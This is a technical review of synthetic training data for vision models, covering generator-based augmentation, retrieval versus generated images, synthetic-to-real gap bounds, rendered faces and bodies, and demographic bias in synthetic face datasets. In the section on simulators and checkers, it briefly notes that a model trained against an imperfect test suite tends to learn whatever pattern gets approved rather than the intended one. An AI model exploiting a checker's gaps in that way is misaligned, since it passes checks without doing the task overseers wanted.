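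An external source helps only if it contains information relevant to the target population, and checking this requires test data from that population. Kulynych and colleagues describe a case where an external source helped. Image generators often ignored parts of a prompt, partly because the web captions they had trained on were short and inaccurate. Researchers fine-tuned a captioning model on carefully chosen, detailed descriptions and used it to rewrite the captions. Generators trained with the new captions followed prompts much better. The improvement came from the detailed descriptions, which supplied information the original captions lacked.

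### Why fitted generators sometimes help

Bootstrapped augmentation can still improve accuracy on the kind of data the developer already has. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch on the same images they used to train the classifier. For one dataset, they also retrained a component that developers normally take from an existing model, so that the generator used no outside information. On microscope images of eight types of blood cell, adding four synthetic images for each real one raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%, which removed a third of the errors.

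The inequality allows this because the classifier had not extracted all the information in the real images. Wang and colleagues suggest that a generator's design helps it learn basic features, such as the shape of a horse, from a few examples. The classifier can then learn those features from the generated images.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how many synthetic images it takes to match a given number of real ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, their fitted formula implies that a developer with 5,000 real images would need about 6,700 synthetic images to match the benefit of another 5,000 real ones. For ImageNet-100, which has larger and more varied photographs in 100 categories, a developer with 26,000 real images would need about 850,000 synthetic ones to match another 26,000 real ones. These formulas are rough, and the CIFAR-10 formula implies that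 a developer starting with 25,000 real images would need fewer synthetic images than real ones, although the researchers report that matching real images always took more. One reason ImageNet-100 required so many synthetic images is that they were too alike, scoring 1.17 on a measure of variety within each category, compared with 2.09 for real images.

Other experiments have found losses as well as gains. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, tested four generators and four classifiers on six datasets. They also derived an upper limit on the classifier's error that weighs the benefit of a larger training set against the cost of inaccurate data. For *n* real images and *α* synthetic images per real one, two of its terms are, leaving out constants,

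2*α*/(1 + *α*) × *d* and 1/√((1 + *α*)*n*).

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions give to any one event. Adding 10,000 synthetic images to 10,000 real ones lowers the size term from 0.0100 to 0.0071 but raises the distance term from zero to *d*. If we ignore the other terms, the limit improves only when *d* is below about 0.003, which is very demanding. Since the limit is only an upper one, accuracy can improve even when the limit gets worse, as it did in several of the experiments.

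Synthetic images tended to help most when the classifier had room to improve and the researchers could detect little difference between real and generated images. But where the gains were largest, ordinary augmentation, which adds cropped, rotated or otherwise altered copies of real images, achieved most of the same improvement with the same number of training steps, and it takes far less computation than training a generator. Ordinary augmentation also adds a little outside information, since someone has to know that a mirror image of a cat still shows a cat.

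### Synthetic images against the images behind them

A developer who uses a commercial or open image generator draws on an external source, the huge collection of other people's images that the generator learned from. The developer could instead search that collection and train on the relevant images directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues compared these two options in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training set, LAION-2B, which contains two billion captioned web images.

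For each category in a recognition task, such as a model of aircraft, a language model wrote captions and Stable Diffusion turned them into images. Geng and colleagues also searched LAION-2B for real images whose captions named the category or whose content was close to it. They filtered both sets in the same way, keeping the 30% of images in each category that best matched their labels, and removed copies of test images from the retrieved set. They then used each set to fine-tune CLIP, a model that relates images to text. To measure the result, they fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output, using the task's own training images. These are the results for aircraft:

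| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Synthetic | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Synthetic | 250,000 | 70.7% |
| Synthetic | 500,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72% |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

On aircraft classification, the task where synthetic images had shown the most promise, retrieved images raised CLIP's accuracy by 17.8 points and an equal number of synthetic images raised it by 3.8. It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 real ones. Adding synthetic images to the full retrieved set reduced accuracy. On four other tasks (textures, cars, flowers and general photographs), retrieved images always did at least as well as synthetic ones, and synthetic images sometimes made CLIP worse.

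This version of CLIP had already trained on LAION-2B, so even the retrieved images were not new to it. They helped because Geng and colleagues had selected the relevant ones. Earlier studies credited generators with the benefit of this selection when they compared synthetic images made for a particular task with unselected real images.

The synthetic images often got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion frequently drew a different arrangement. To test whether these errors or the generator's artifacts mattered more, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This adds the generator's artifacts but, at moderate strength, keeps the engines in the right places. Even slight changes reduced accuracy on aircraft. But moderately altered photographs were still much better for training than fully synthetic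 images, so both problems contributed.

Geng and colleagues list several limits to their study. They tested only CLIP, with one standard method of fine-tuning, and measured accuracy but not fairness or robustness. Stable Diffusion was the only modern text-to-image model whose training images were public. Retrieval is also impossible when the original images are confidential, and a generator may be the only way to benefit from them. They mention one study in which synthetic medical images beat retrieved ones, but its researchers had first adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images, so the generator had a source of information that the search of LAION lacked.

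No later method appears to have beaten retrieval under the same conditions. *Beyond Objects* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on five or ten real images per category before generating more. This method outperformed earlier synthetic methods on aircraft, cars and birds, but that does not show that it would beat searching the original collection. In November 2026 Kua and Song still described retrieved images as matching or beating synthetic ones. Generators that produce better-looking images may not change this, since classifiers trained on images from newer models often do worse on real photographs, according to *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026).

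### A synthetic dataset that beat the real one

Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, report a result that seems to suggest generated data can add information its source lacks. They trained classifiers entirely on synthetic versions of ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 real images, and tested them on real photographs. These classifiers did worse than those trained on the real images when the two training sets were the same size, but better once the synthetic set was three or four times as large.

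| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images | 77.26% |
| Synthetic images, same number | 69.40% |
| Synthetic images, four times as many | 79.26% |
| Real images with Mixup, an ordinary augmentation method | 81.58% |
| Real images plus twice as many synthetic ones | 82.22% |

DINOv2 first summarised each real image as 768 numbers. A diffusion model then learned to generate synthetic images from these summaries. It could generate several images from the same summary by starting from different random noise. Each synthetic image is therefore a variation on a particular real one.

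Karthikeyan and colleagues say that only the target dataset is available in their setting. But DINOv2 had already learned from a large collection of outside images, and its summaries reflect that training. When the researchers used a diffusion model that received only the category name, accuracy never rose above 68.5%, however many images they generated. Using DINOv2's summaries instead raised accuracy by more than ten points. Some of this gain may come from having a detailed description of each image rather than from the outside images. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a summarising model trained only on ImageNet-100.

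The best synthetic set also did worse than the real images alone with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup reached 81.58% without a generator, 2.3 points higher. So the baseline classifier, at 77.26%, evidently did not use all the information in the real images. Because all the classifiers had the same training settings, those trained on larger synthetic sets probably also took more training steps, which may explain part of their gain.

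Combining real and synthetic images gave the best result in the table, but it was only 0.64 points above Mixup, and the researchers do not report how much accuracy varied between runs. They also did not try Mixup and synthetic images together. The experiment is good evidence that generated variations can help a classifier make better use of real images, but it doesn't show that a generator can add information without an outside source.

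### Simulators and checkers as outside sources

Li and colleagues extend the inequality to cover generators that do have outside help. If *S* is a signal from outside, then the information available to the learner is

*I*(*W*; *X*, *S*) = *I*(*W*; *X*) + *I*(*W*; *S* | *X*).

The last term is the information in the signal that is not in the data. Li and colleagues argue that synthetic data can keep improving a model only while this term is above zero.

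The information a simulator adds comes from its programmers' knowledge of physics or geometry. *SynGallery* (2026) tested this on a system for recognising paintings. Museum catalogue photographs are usually taken in a studio, but visitors see paintings in a gallery and from various positions. The researchers used the catalogue photographs to render paintings in virtual galleries from several viewpoints. With 12,403 training images in each case, the system scored 73.47 on a measure of recognition precision when trained on the renders, compared with 67.18 when trained on the catalogue photographs.

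Here synthetic images outperformed the photographs they were made from, without outnumbering them. The inequality still holds, because the rendering software applied rules of perspective that the photographs did not contain. With these rules, the software can show how a known painting looks from the side, but not what a painting missing from the photographs looks like.

A test suite adds information through selection. Suppose a language model writes 100 programs to solve a problem, and five of them work. If it trained on all 100, it would mostly learn from mistakes. A test suite can run each program and keep only the five that pass. The model wrote all of the resulting training data, but the test suite supplied the information about which programs work.

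When 5% of programs pass their tests, each test verdict adds at most 0.29 bits of information, so 100 verdicts add at most 29 bits. If the model never writes a working program, every verdict is the same and the tests add nothing. Li and colleagues point out that the process needs both random variation to produce candidates and an outside signal to choose among them.

A proof checker does the same for mathematics by confirming that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Li and colleagues cite systems that combined such checking with search and reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In principle, the checker's verdicts follow from the axioms, just as chess strategy follows from the rules of chess. A learner with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from them, but real models gain a great deal. A test suite usually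 adds information as well as computation, because somebody had to decide what the program should do.

If a checker's tests miss a type of error, programs with that error will pass and the model will learn from them. Li and colleagues warn that a model tends to learn the simplest pattern that gets approved, even if it isn't the intended one.

The checker that filters generated data also has to stay independent of the model being trained. In one experiment, a language model judged whether answers met users' requirements without being told what those requirements were, then trained on its own verdicts over several rounds. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each round and ended up rejecting nearly everything. Filtering can protect repeated training only if the filter does not drift this way.

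Code and mathematics are unusual in having reliable checkers that take little effort to run. No program can confirm that a synthetic patient has realistic symptoms of a rare disease. Information about those symptoms has to come from doctors, published research or more patients.

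## Whether models trained on synthetic images work on real ones

A renderer can apply the rules of perspective correctly and still produce pictures that don't look like photographs. A model trained on these pictures may do worse on real images, which researchers call the synthetic-to-real gap. The gap varies widely. Networks trained on Microsoft's rendered faces have roughly matched networks trained on photographs, while a classifier trained on the output of a 2025 image generator recognised only one real photograph in ten.

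### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of a yes-or-no classifier that trains on one kind of data and works on another. For a classifier *h* trained on synthetic images and used on real ones, the limit is

*ε*_real(*h*) ≤ *ε*_syn(*h*) + ½*d*(syn, real) + *λ*.

The term *ε*_syn(*h*) is the classifier's error on synthetic images. Developers can usually make it small.

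The divergence, *d*, measures how much synthetic and real images differ. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced may disagree with each other at different rates on synthetic and real images. The largest difference between these two rates, over all possible pairs of classifiers, is ½*d*. Differences between the images that could never affect a classifier's answer don't count, so *d* is less strict than the total variation distance in Kua and Song's limit, which counts every difference.

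The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both kinds of image. It is large when the synthetic and real labels follow different rules. For example, if a simulator labels parked bicycles as vehicles and human annotators don't, no classifier can match both sets of labels.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of renders, ½*d* is 10 points and *λ* is 4 points. Its error on photographs is then at most 19%. The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

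Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training another classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones, much as in the "Name That Dataset" game. If this classifier can only guess, the divergence is zero. If it is right 90% of the time, ½*d* comes to about 80 points, and the bound is too high to be useful. Renders that look slightly too clean could produce that result even if the difference wouldn't hurt a model's performance. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error.

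A gap in appearance can raise the divergence, for example when synthetic asphalt looks like plastic. So can a gap in content, for example when synthetic streets contain no prams. A better renderer would fix only the appearance gap. One way to separate the two is to remove colour and texture from both sets of images, for example by converting them to depth maps, and see how much of the gap remains. Mismatched labels raise *λ* instead.

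### Four ways to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is to make synthetic images more realistic. *Play and Learn* (2016) took street scenes from a photorealistic video game, which could supply a label for every pixel, and used them to improve a method for estimating depth. *Effective Use of Synthetic Data for Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2018) trained two networks only on synthetic street scenes and compared them on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. One network classified each pixel, while the other detected whole objects and then outlined them. The detector did better on foreground objects such as cars. The proposed explanation is that synthetic objects have natural shapes even where their textures look wrong, and a detector relies more on shape.

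Domain randomisation relies on variety more than realism. For each image, the developer draws the textures, lighting, camera angle and object positions at random from wide ranges, so many of the images look unrealistic, such as a striped table under a green lamp. When no texture or colour reliably goes with an object, the model has to learn the object's shape. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres.

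Manufacturers can use the same method to recognise parts. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on sets of 4,000 randomised renders and tested them on 508 photographs of 32 industrial objects. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 95.1%, where a predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the labelled one by at least half. How the images varied seemed to matter more than how many there were. Dropping the objects into place with simulated physics helped, as did using coloured lights and random materials. Factories are a favourable setting, however, because the developer knows which parts will appear and often has exact digital models of them, so the synthetic and real images differ little in content.

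Another option is to translate the rendered images into a realistic style. As in a GAN, one network alters each rendered image while a second tries to tell the altered images from real photographs. A penalty for large changes helps keep the labels valid. Shrivastava and colleagues applied this method to rendered eyes in 2017. However, the network may move the edge of an eyelid without the label moving with it. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues therefore consider translation unsuitable for precise labels, such as the exact outline of a nose, in *Fake it till you make it* (2021).

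Developers can also change what the model learns from the images instead of changing the images themselves. In domain-adversarial training, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. One part of the network uses the features to identify the object, and another uses them to classify the image as synthetic or real. The developer trains the network to produce features that make the first part more accurate and the second less accurate. Only the synthetic images need object labels.

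This reduces the divergence between the features of synthetic and real images, but it can increase *λ*. Suppose half of the synthetic images contain a car, compared with a tenth of the real ones. The two sets of features can match overall only if some real images without cars have the same features as synthetic images with cars. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a survey by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), cites a study that found only limited gains from the method in object detection. Objects take up a small part of most images, so the aligned features mainly describe the background.

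### Rendered people

The strongest evidence for realistic rendering is Microsoft's work on synthetic people, which began with FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 faces. For each face, software samples a shape from a statistical model of the 511 scans, adds a random expression, skin texture, hairstyle and outfit, and lights the head with one of 448 recorded environments. Because the software makes these choices independently, a feminine face sometimes gets a beard. Artists made the 512 hairstyles, and a full head of hair has over 100,000 strands. Wood and colleagues estimate that rendering the whole set would cost about $7,200, not counting the work of building the system.

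They used the faces for two tasks. Face parsing assigns every pixel to a category such as skin, nose or hair, and landmark localisation finds 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes. They then trained the same networks on real photographs for comparison.

| Test on real photographs | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face parsing, Helen (F1 score, higher is better) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
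| Face parsing, LaPa (F1 score, higher is better) | 90.9 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Landmarks, 300W common (error, lower is better) | 3.37 | 3.09 | 2.72 |
| Landmarks, 300W challenging (error, lower is better) | 5.77 | 4.86 | 4.52 |

The landmark error is the average distance between predicted and labelled points, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. Networks trained on synthetic data did better in three of the four comparisons, even though those trained on real data could learn the quirks of the collection that supplied the test images. In face parsing, synthetic data gave better results than real data on Helen, which has 2,000 real training images, and worse results on LaPa, which has 18,176. Synthetic data may therefore have done better partly because real labelled faces were scarce.

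The scores also depend on real labels, although the study's subtitle includes the phrase "synthetic data alone". The renderer places the jawline points on the three-dimensional jaw, whereas human annotators follow the edge of the face in the picture. To correct for such differences, Wood and colleagues trained a small second network to convert predicted labels to the annotators' convention, using real labels but no real images. Without this conversion, the error on the challenging photographs rose from 4.86 to 8.43. The network trained on real data had an error of 5.71 without conversion.

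This mismatch is in *λ*, and more realistic rendering would not remove it. Anyone who needs to follow the annotators' convention will need some real labels, though the mismatch matters less for other applications.

Simple changes to the training images also had a large effect on accuracy. Renders are unnaturally clean, so the researchers added noise and blur, altered the colours, and rotated and warped the images. Without these changes, the error on the challenging photographs was 7.87, and training on synthetic data no longer gave better results than training on real data. Leaving out hair and clothing raised the error by much less, to 5.37.

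### Labels that people cannot make

Rendering has a bigger advantage when the task needs dense labels, which assign a value to every pixel or mark hundreds of points. A complete depth map for an image of 384 by 512 pixels needs 196,608 distances, and nobody can judge these by eye. *Learning from Synthetic Humans* (2017) therefore used rendered people to train networks to estimate depth and outline body parts. Wood and colleagues used their rendered faces to train a network to predict 679 landmarks instead of 68. They thought a person could not label so many consistently, which is also why they could show examples of the results but not a score.

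Real depth data usually come from special sensors or laboratories with many cameras. Both capture fine hair and shiny or transparent surfaces such as glasses poorly, and the recordings include few people or places. In *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) replaced such data with 300,000 renders of faces and bodies, which they used to train models for depth, for surface normals (the direction each point on a surface faces) and for separating a person from the background.

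Their main rival was Sapiens, a family of models that first learned from 300 million real images without labels. Training the largest of them took 1,024 processors 18 days. An online summary of *DAViD* gives these errors on real images, with lower figures better throughout:

| Test | DAViD, 0.34 billion parameters | Sapiens, 0.34 billion | Sapiens, 2.16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, Goliath faces | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.158 |
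| Depth, Goliath full bodies | 0.334 | 0.690 | 0.266 |
| Depth, Hi4D | 0.072 | 0.116 | 0.095 |
| Normals, Goliath faces | 17.15° | 18.86° | 16.04° |
| Normals, Goliath full bodies | 14.60° | 15.72° | 11.49° |
| Normals, Hi4D | 15.37° | 15.04° | 12.14° |

DAViD beat the Sapiens model of its own size on five of the six tests. It also beat the largest Sapiens model on two of the three depth tests, with about a thirteenth of the computation per image. But that larger model did better on every test of surface normals, so the abstract's claim of "no loss in accuracy" is too strong. The real labels in these tests miss some fine detail, which may hide some of DAViD's strengths.

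The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate synthetic from real data, because both models relied on both. Sapiens trained on real images before learning depth and normals from 500,000 synthetic ones. DAViD's training images were all synthetic, but according to *From Frames to Sequences* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), it started from DINOv2, which had already learned from real images. Both models got general knowledge of what things look like from real images and their labels from renders.

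Miao and colleagues also report that DAViD sometimes mistakes a tattoo or a pattern of light for a change in the body's shape, and that its estimates can flicker from one video frame to the next. They trained a model on still images and on clips of synthetic people animated with recorded human movements. They report the best results so far on two benchmarks, Hi4D and THuman2.1. Hi4D is the better evidence, because THuman is a series of body scans that Saleh and colleagues class as synthetic.

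### Better-looking images, worse training data

Building such a renderer takes artists, scans and years of work, while a text-to-image model needs only a prompt. Each new generation of these models has produced more convincing pictures. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Krzysztof Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether the pictures had also become better training data by comparing thirteen openly available models released between 2022 and 2025.

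Researchers picked 200 categories from ImageNet, such as "goldfish" and "school bus", and had each image model generate 500 images per category from the name alone. They trained a separate classifier on each model's 100,000 images and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. They also used images from five of the models to train networks to detect and outline objects.

| Training images | Release | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on synthetic images from the same model | Detection (average precision) | Outlining (mean overlap) |
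|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 3.1 | 12.6 |

The oldest model produced the best training data on every measure, and the newest produced the worst, but the decline between them was uneven. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, gave an accuracy of 30.5%, well below that of the later Stable Diffusion 3.0. "Turbo" models, which are adapted to generate images in fewer steps, did particularly badly, and accuracy with SDXL-Turbo was 10.3%.

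The detection and outlining networks started from a network pretrained on real ImageNet photographs, but their scores still declined. Another AI model, SAM3, drew the boxes and outlines for both the real and the synthetic images, so the scores measure agreement with SAM3 rather than with human annotators. SAM3's mistakes are unlikely to explain the ranking, since it labelled the real training images too.

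The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures misclassified only 2.1% of new pictures from the same source but about 90.1% of photographs. It had clearly learned its training images, so the problem lies in the other two terms of the bound, *λ* and the divergence. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised synthetic images comparatively well, so a single network can handle both kinds of image to some extent, and *λ* is probably less important than the divergence. The researchers looked for the causes of the divergence in both content and appearance.

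### Density and coverage

To examine content, they used two measures that Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020. They used the vision model CLIP to represent each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. Around each real image, they then drew a neighbourhood extending to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour.

- **Density** is the average number of these neighbourhoods that a synthetic image falls into, divided by *k*. It is high when synthetic images lie where real images are common.
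- **Coverage** is the share of real images with at least one synthetic image in their neighbourhood. It is high when the synthetic images include most of the variety in the real ones.

If a generator made 1,000 near-copies of one typical dog photograph, density would be high because every copy would resemble several real pictures, but coverage would be close to zero. Both measures require a good sample of real images, so a developer who has none cannot use them.

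Classifiers did better when coverage was high and density was low. Many of the worst sets of training images had high density, which means the generator kept producing similar, typical pictures. The newer models tend to put the object in the centre, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had both low density and low coverage, which suggests that their images no longer resembled real photographs.

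This seems to happen partly because newer models follow prompts more closely. Models that scored higher on tests of how well images match text produced worse training images when the prompt was only a category name. Adamkiewicz and colleagues suspect a trade-off. A user who asks for a goldfish probably wants a clear picture of a typical one, but a classifier also needs to learn from goldfish that are half hidden, badly lit or at the edge of the frame.

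### Texture and fine detail

To study the effect of appearance, the researchers trained classifiers on altered versions of the images. The gap between real and synthetic training data narrowed when they used depth maps, which keep shapes and layout but remove colour and texture. The gap was much wider for a classifier that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain texture but almost no overall shape. Filtering the images gave a similar result. Classifiers trained on smooth, large-scale patterns performed nearly as well as the full images would suggest, but those trained on fine detail did not.

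Some of the detail is lost through compression. These models work on a compressed version of an image and then decode it into pixels. Training on real photographs that had been compressed and decoded this way lowered accuracy on fine detail alone from 51.6% to about 37.5%. Accuracy on full images fell much less, from 73.0% to 70.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5's older compressor and to 70.6% with Flux's newer one. Since the two compressors did almost equally well, compression can't explain why the newer models make worse training data.

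The textures of synthetic images were already a known problem. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe PASTA, a method based on the observation that fine detail varies less in synthetic images than in real ones. PASTA splits each image into patterns of different scales and randomly changes the strength of each pattern without moving it, so objects keep their shapes but their textures vary more. Detectors trained on the altered images did significantly better on real ones.

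### What detailed captions repair

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tried richer prompts. A language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, including the background, and the generators produced new images from these descriptions. This improved accuracy, especially for the models that had done badly with category names. The images became more varied and their shapes and layout improved, but texture and fine detail hardly changed.

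According to the paper's results section, captions raised coverage substantially and lowered density. But according to its introduction, the captioned images were high in density and low in coverage. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the accuracy gains fit the results section better.

The variety in the synthetic images came from the real photographs that the captions described. When the researchers used only 100 captions per category and generated five images from each, the models that relied most on captions lost some of the benefit. The procedure is a best case for what prompts can achieve, because a developer who wants entirely synthetic data would not normally have 100,000 real photographs to describe. The researchers themselves call it impractical.

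The study also covers only 200 categories and no commercial models, and its newest generator dates from August 2025. The researchers used the same guidance setting, which controls how strictly a model follows its prompt, for models that may work best with different settings. The decline is probably too large for this to explain all of it. The decline also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that photographs retrieved from a generator's training set are better training data than the generator's synthetic images.

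### Realism or variety

Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found variety more effective than realism at narrowing the synthetic-to-real gap. The text-to-image results support this, because the pictures looked better while their variety shrank. The evidence from rendered people is less clear. According to the summary of *DAViD*, training on its renders gave a depth error of 0.253 on Goliath, compared with 0.278 for RenderPeople, a commercial set of scans, and 0.495 for the older scans in THuman2.0. The DAViD renders have much finer hair and clothing, but they also show a wider range of people and places, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of realism from that of variety. Realism probably matters most when the label itself depends on fine detail, such as the direction of the cloth inside a fold.

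Designers can randomise only what they think of, which limits how much variety can help. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that some real-world variation is unpredictable, and they doubt that synthetic data can ever completely close the gap with real data.

They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real images and detectors trained on synthetic ones differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple cues into whole objects. This doesn't fit easily with the texture findings, which point to fine detail, though those come from a different task. If the evidence about later layers is right, a detector trained on synthetic images already has most of the low-level features it needs. That may be why adding even a few real images often improves such detectors substantially.

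## Whether synthetic faces and records reduce bias

A network trained on synthetic images may work well on real photographs on average but badly for some groups of people. Synthetic data could help with this, because a designer can generate equal numbers of images for each group, which collected datasets rarely contain. So far, networks trained on most synthetic face datasets have been less accurate for every group than networks trained on real photographs, and studies disagree about whether the gaps in accuracy between groups grow or shrink.

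### Why researchers invent faces

A face recognition network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system measures how similar the embeddings of two photographs are and decides that they show the same person if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. The network has to learn to ignore differences such as lighting or a new beard, so it needs many photographs of each of thousands of people.

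Researchers usually built datasets of real faces by scraping the web for pictures of celebrities, without asking them. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 large datasets of this kind. Ten were no longer available from their makers, and three had never been public. The website for Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which had about 10 million images of 100,000 people, went offline in 2019. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025) attributes the dataset's withdrawal to privacy and ethical concerns, though *Beyond Real Faces* notes that nobody clearly acknowledged the motive. Copies of many withdrawn datasets still circulate.

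Synthetic face datasets are usually compared with CASIA-WebFace, which contains 494,414 images of 10,575 people scraped from the film website IMDb. According to Vidal and colleagues, its faces are 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian. A set of synthetic faces could therefore be more demographically balanced and avoid using real people's photos without their consent.

### Fifty pictures of one invented person

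Training a face recognition network takes many different pictures of each person, which are harder to generate than single pictures of many people. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, used an existing recognition network to convert real photographs into embeddings of 512 numbers, then trained a generator to rebuild each photograph from its embedding. To invent a person, they drew 512 random numbers and checked that the result was not too similar to anyone already invented. They made more pictures of the same person by applying small random changes to the embedding, and used another step to turn the head. They discarded pictures that differed too much from the original face or closely matched a real person in the generator's training data.

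Earlier synthetic datasets suffered from identity drift. Their images varied in age, pose and lighting about as much as real ones, but a folder meant to hold one person sometimes contained faces of apparently different genders or races. A network trained on such a folder learns to match faces that look like different people.

The resulting dataset, VFace10K, has 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people. Networks trained on it averaged 93.89% on five standard tests with real photographs, compared with 94.79% for CASIA-WebFace. A version with 12 million images reached 94.93%. However, the generator was trained on WebFace4M, a set of 4 million scraped photographs, and a recognition network trained directly on those photographs reached 97.23%. As in Geng and colleagues' work on aircraft, the photographs used to train the generator were better training data than the images it produced.

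This procedure does not balance the groups. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) added that step in *SynthFaces*. They collected about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, labelled each by race, age and gender with the FairFace classifier, and trained a small model to produce new embeddings for any combination of labels. They then generated equal numbers of embeddings for each combination and turned them into pictures with an existing generator, Arc2Face. *VariFace* (2024) describes a similar two-stage process, which first generates a balanced set of people and then several pictures of each. Both methods are based on the assumption that fairness requires equal numbers in each category, and both depend on how accurately software can assign people to categories from their faces. They do not balance unlabelled traits, such as the range of skin tones within a racial category.

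### Conflicting results

Wu and colleagues tested for bias on two sets of real photographs, each divided into eight groups by race and gender. BFW has equal numbers of people and images in each group. BA-test also equalises head pose, image quality and brightness, so that a group does not score badly just because its photographs are darker. For each network, they set a single threshold at which it wrongly matched 10% of pairs showing different people. They then measured the share of same-person pairs in each group that the network recognised.

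| Training data | BA-test, worst group | BA-test, best group | BFW, worst group | BFW, best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 93.1% | 98.3% | 63.4% | 84.5% |
| HSFace10K (synthetic) | 85.1% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 74.6% |
| VFace10K (synthetic) | 82.2% | 94.9% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

Training on CASIA-WebFace gave a subgroup gap of 1.0 point on BA-test and 5.1 points on BFW. Training on the six synthetic datasets gave gaps of 5.2 to 12.7 points on BA-test and 8.2 to 21.2 points on BFW. Asian women account for most of VFace10K's 12.7-point gap on BA-test, which would be 2.2 points without them.

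These differences look less decisive when expressed as ratios. On BA-test, the network trained on real faces missed 1.2% of pairs in its worst group and 0.2% in its best, a ratio of about 5.5. The network trained on VFace10K missed 17.8% and 5.1%, a ratio of 3.5. By this measure, the synthetic data gave the more equal result on both BA-test and BFW. But the VFace10K network missed more pairs in every group, so few people would call it fairer.

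Borsukiewicz and colleagues gathered results on another benchmark, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has about 80,000 photographs of 12,000 people in four groups. Its accuracy score counts both missed and false matches, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 1.9 |
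| VariFace (synthetic) | 93.6% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 4.1 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 7.9 |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 84.2% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 6.1 |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 80.7% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 8.8 |
| DigiFace-1M (synthetic) | 65.6% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 7.0 |

Eleven of the twelve synthetic datasets gave lower accuracy than CASIA-WebFace for all four groups. Some of them, including Vec2Face, the predecessor of Vec2Face+, still had smaller gaps between groups. Every dataset in the comparison, real or synthetic, gave the best results for Caucasian faces.

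VariFace is the exception, beating CASIA-WebFace for every group and nearly halving the gap between groups. However, the comparison doesn't give the number of VariFace images, which affects performance. With 500,000 images, VariFace did slightly worse than CASIA-WebFace on the five standard tests. It did better only with more images, reaching 95.67% with 6 million. Its makers have not released the images, so other researchers cannot easily check the result. WebFace4M, a real dataset much larger than CASIA-WebFace, did better than VariFace for every group and had less than half its gap.

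Microsoft made DigiFace-1M from the same 511 scans as FaceSynthetics, so its results are relevant to Whitney and Norman's worry about FaceSynthetics. Models trained on DigiFace-1M were least accurate on African faces. But they performed poorly on every group, and the rendered faces look unnatural, so limited coverage of Black faces is only one possible cause.

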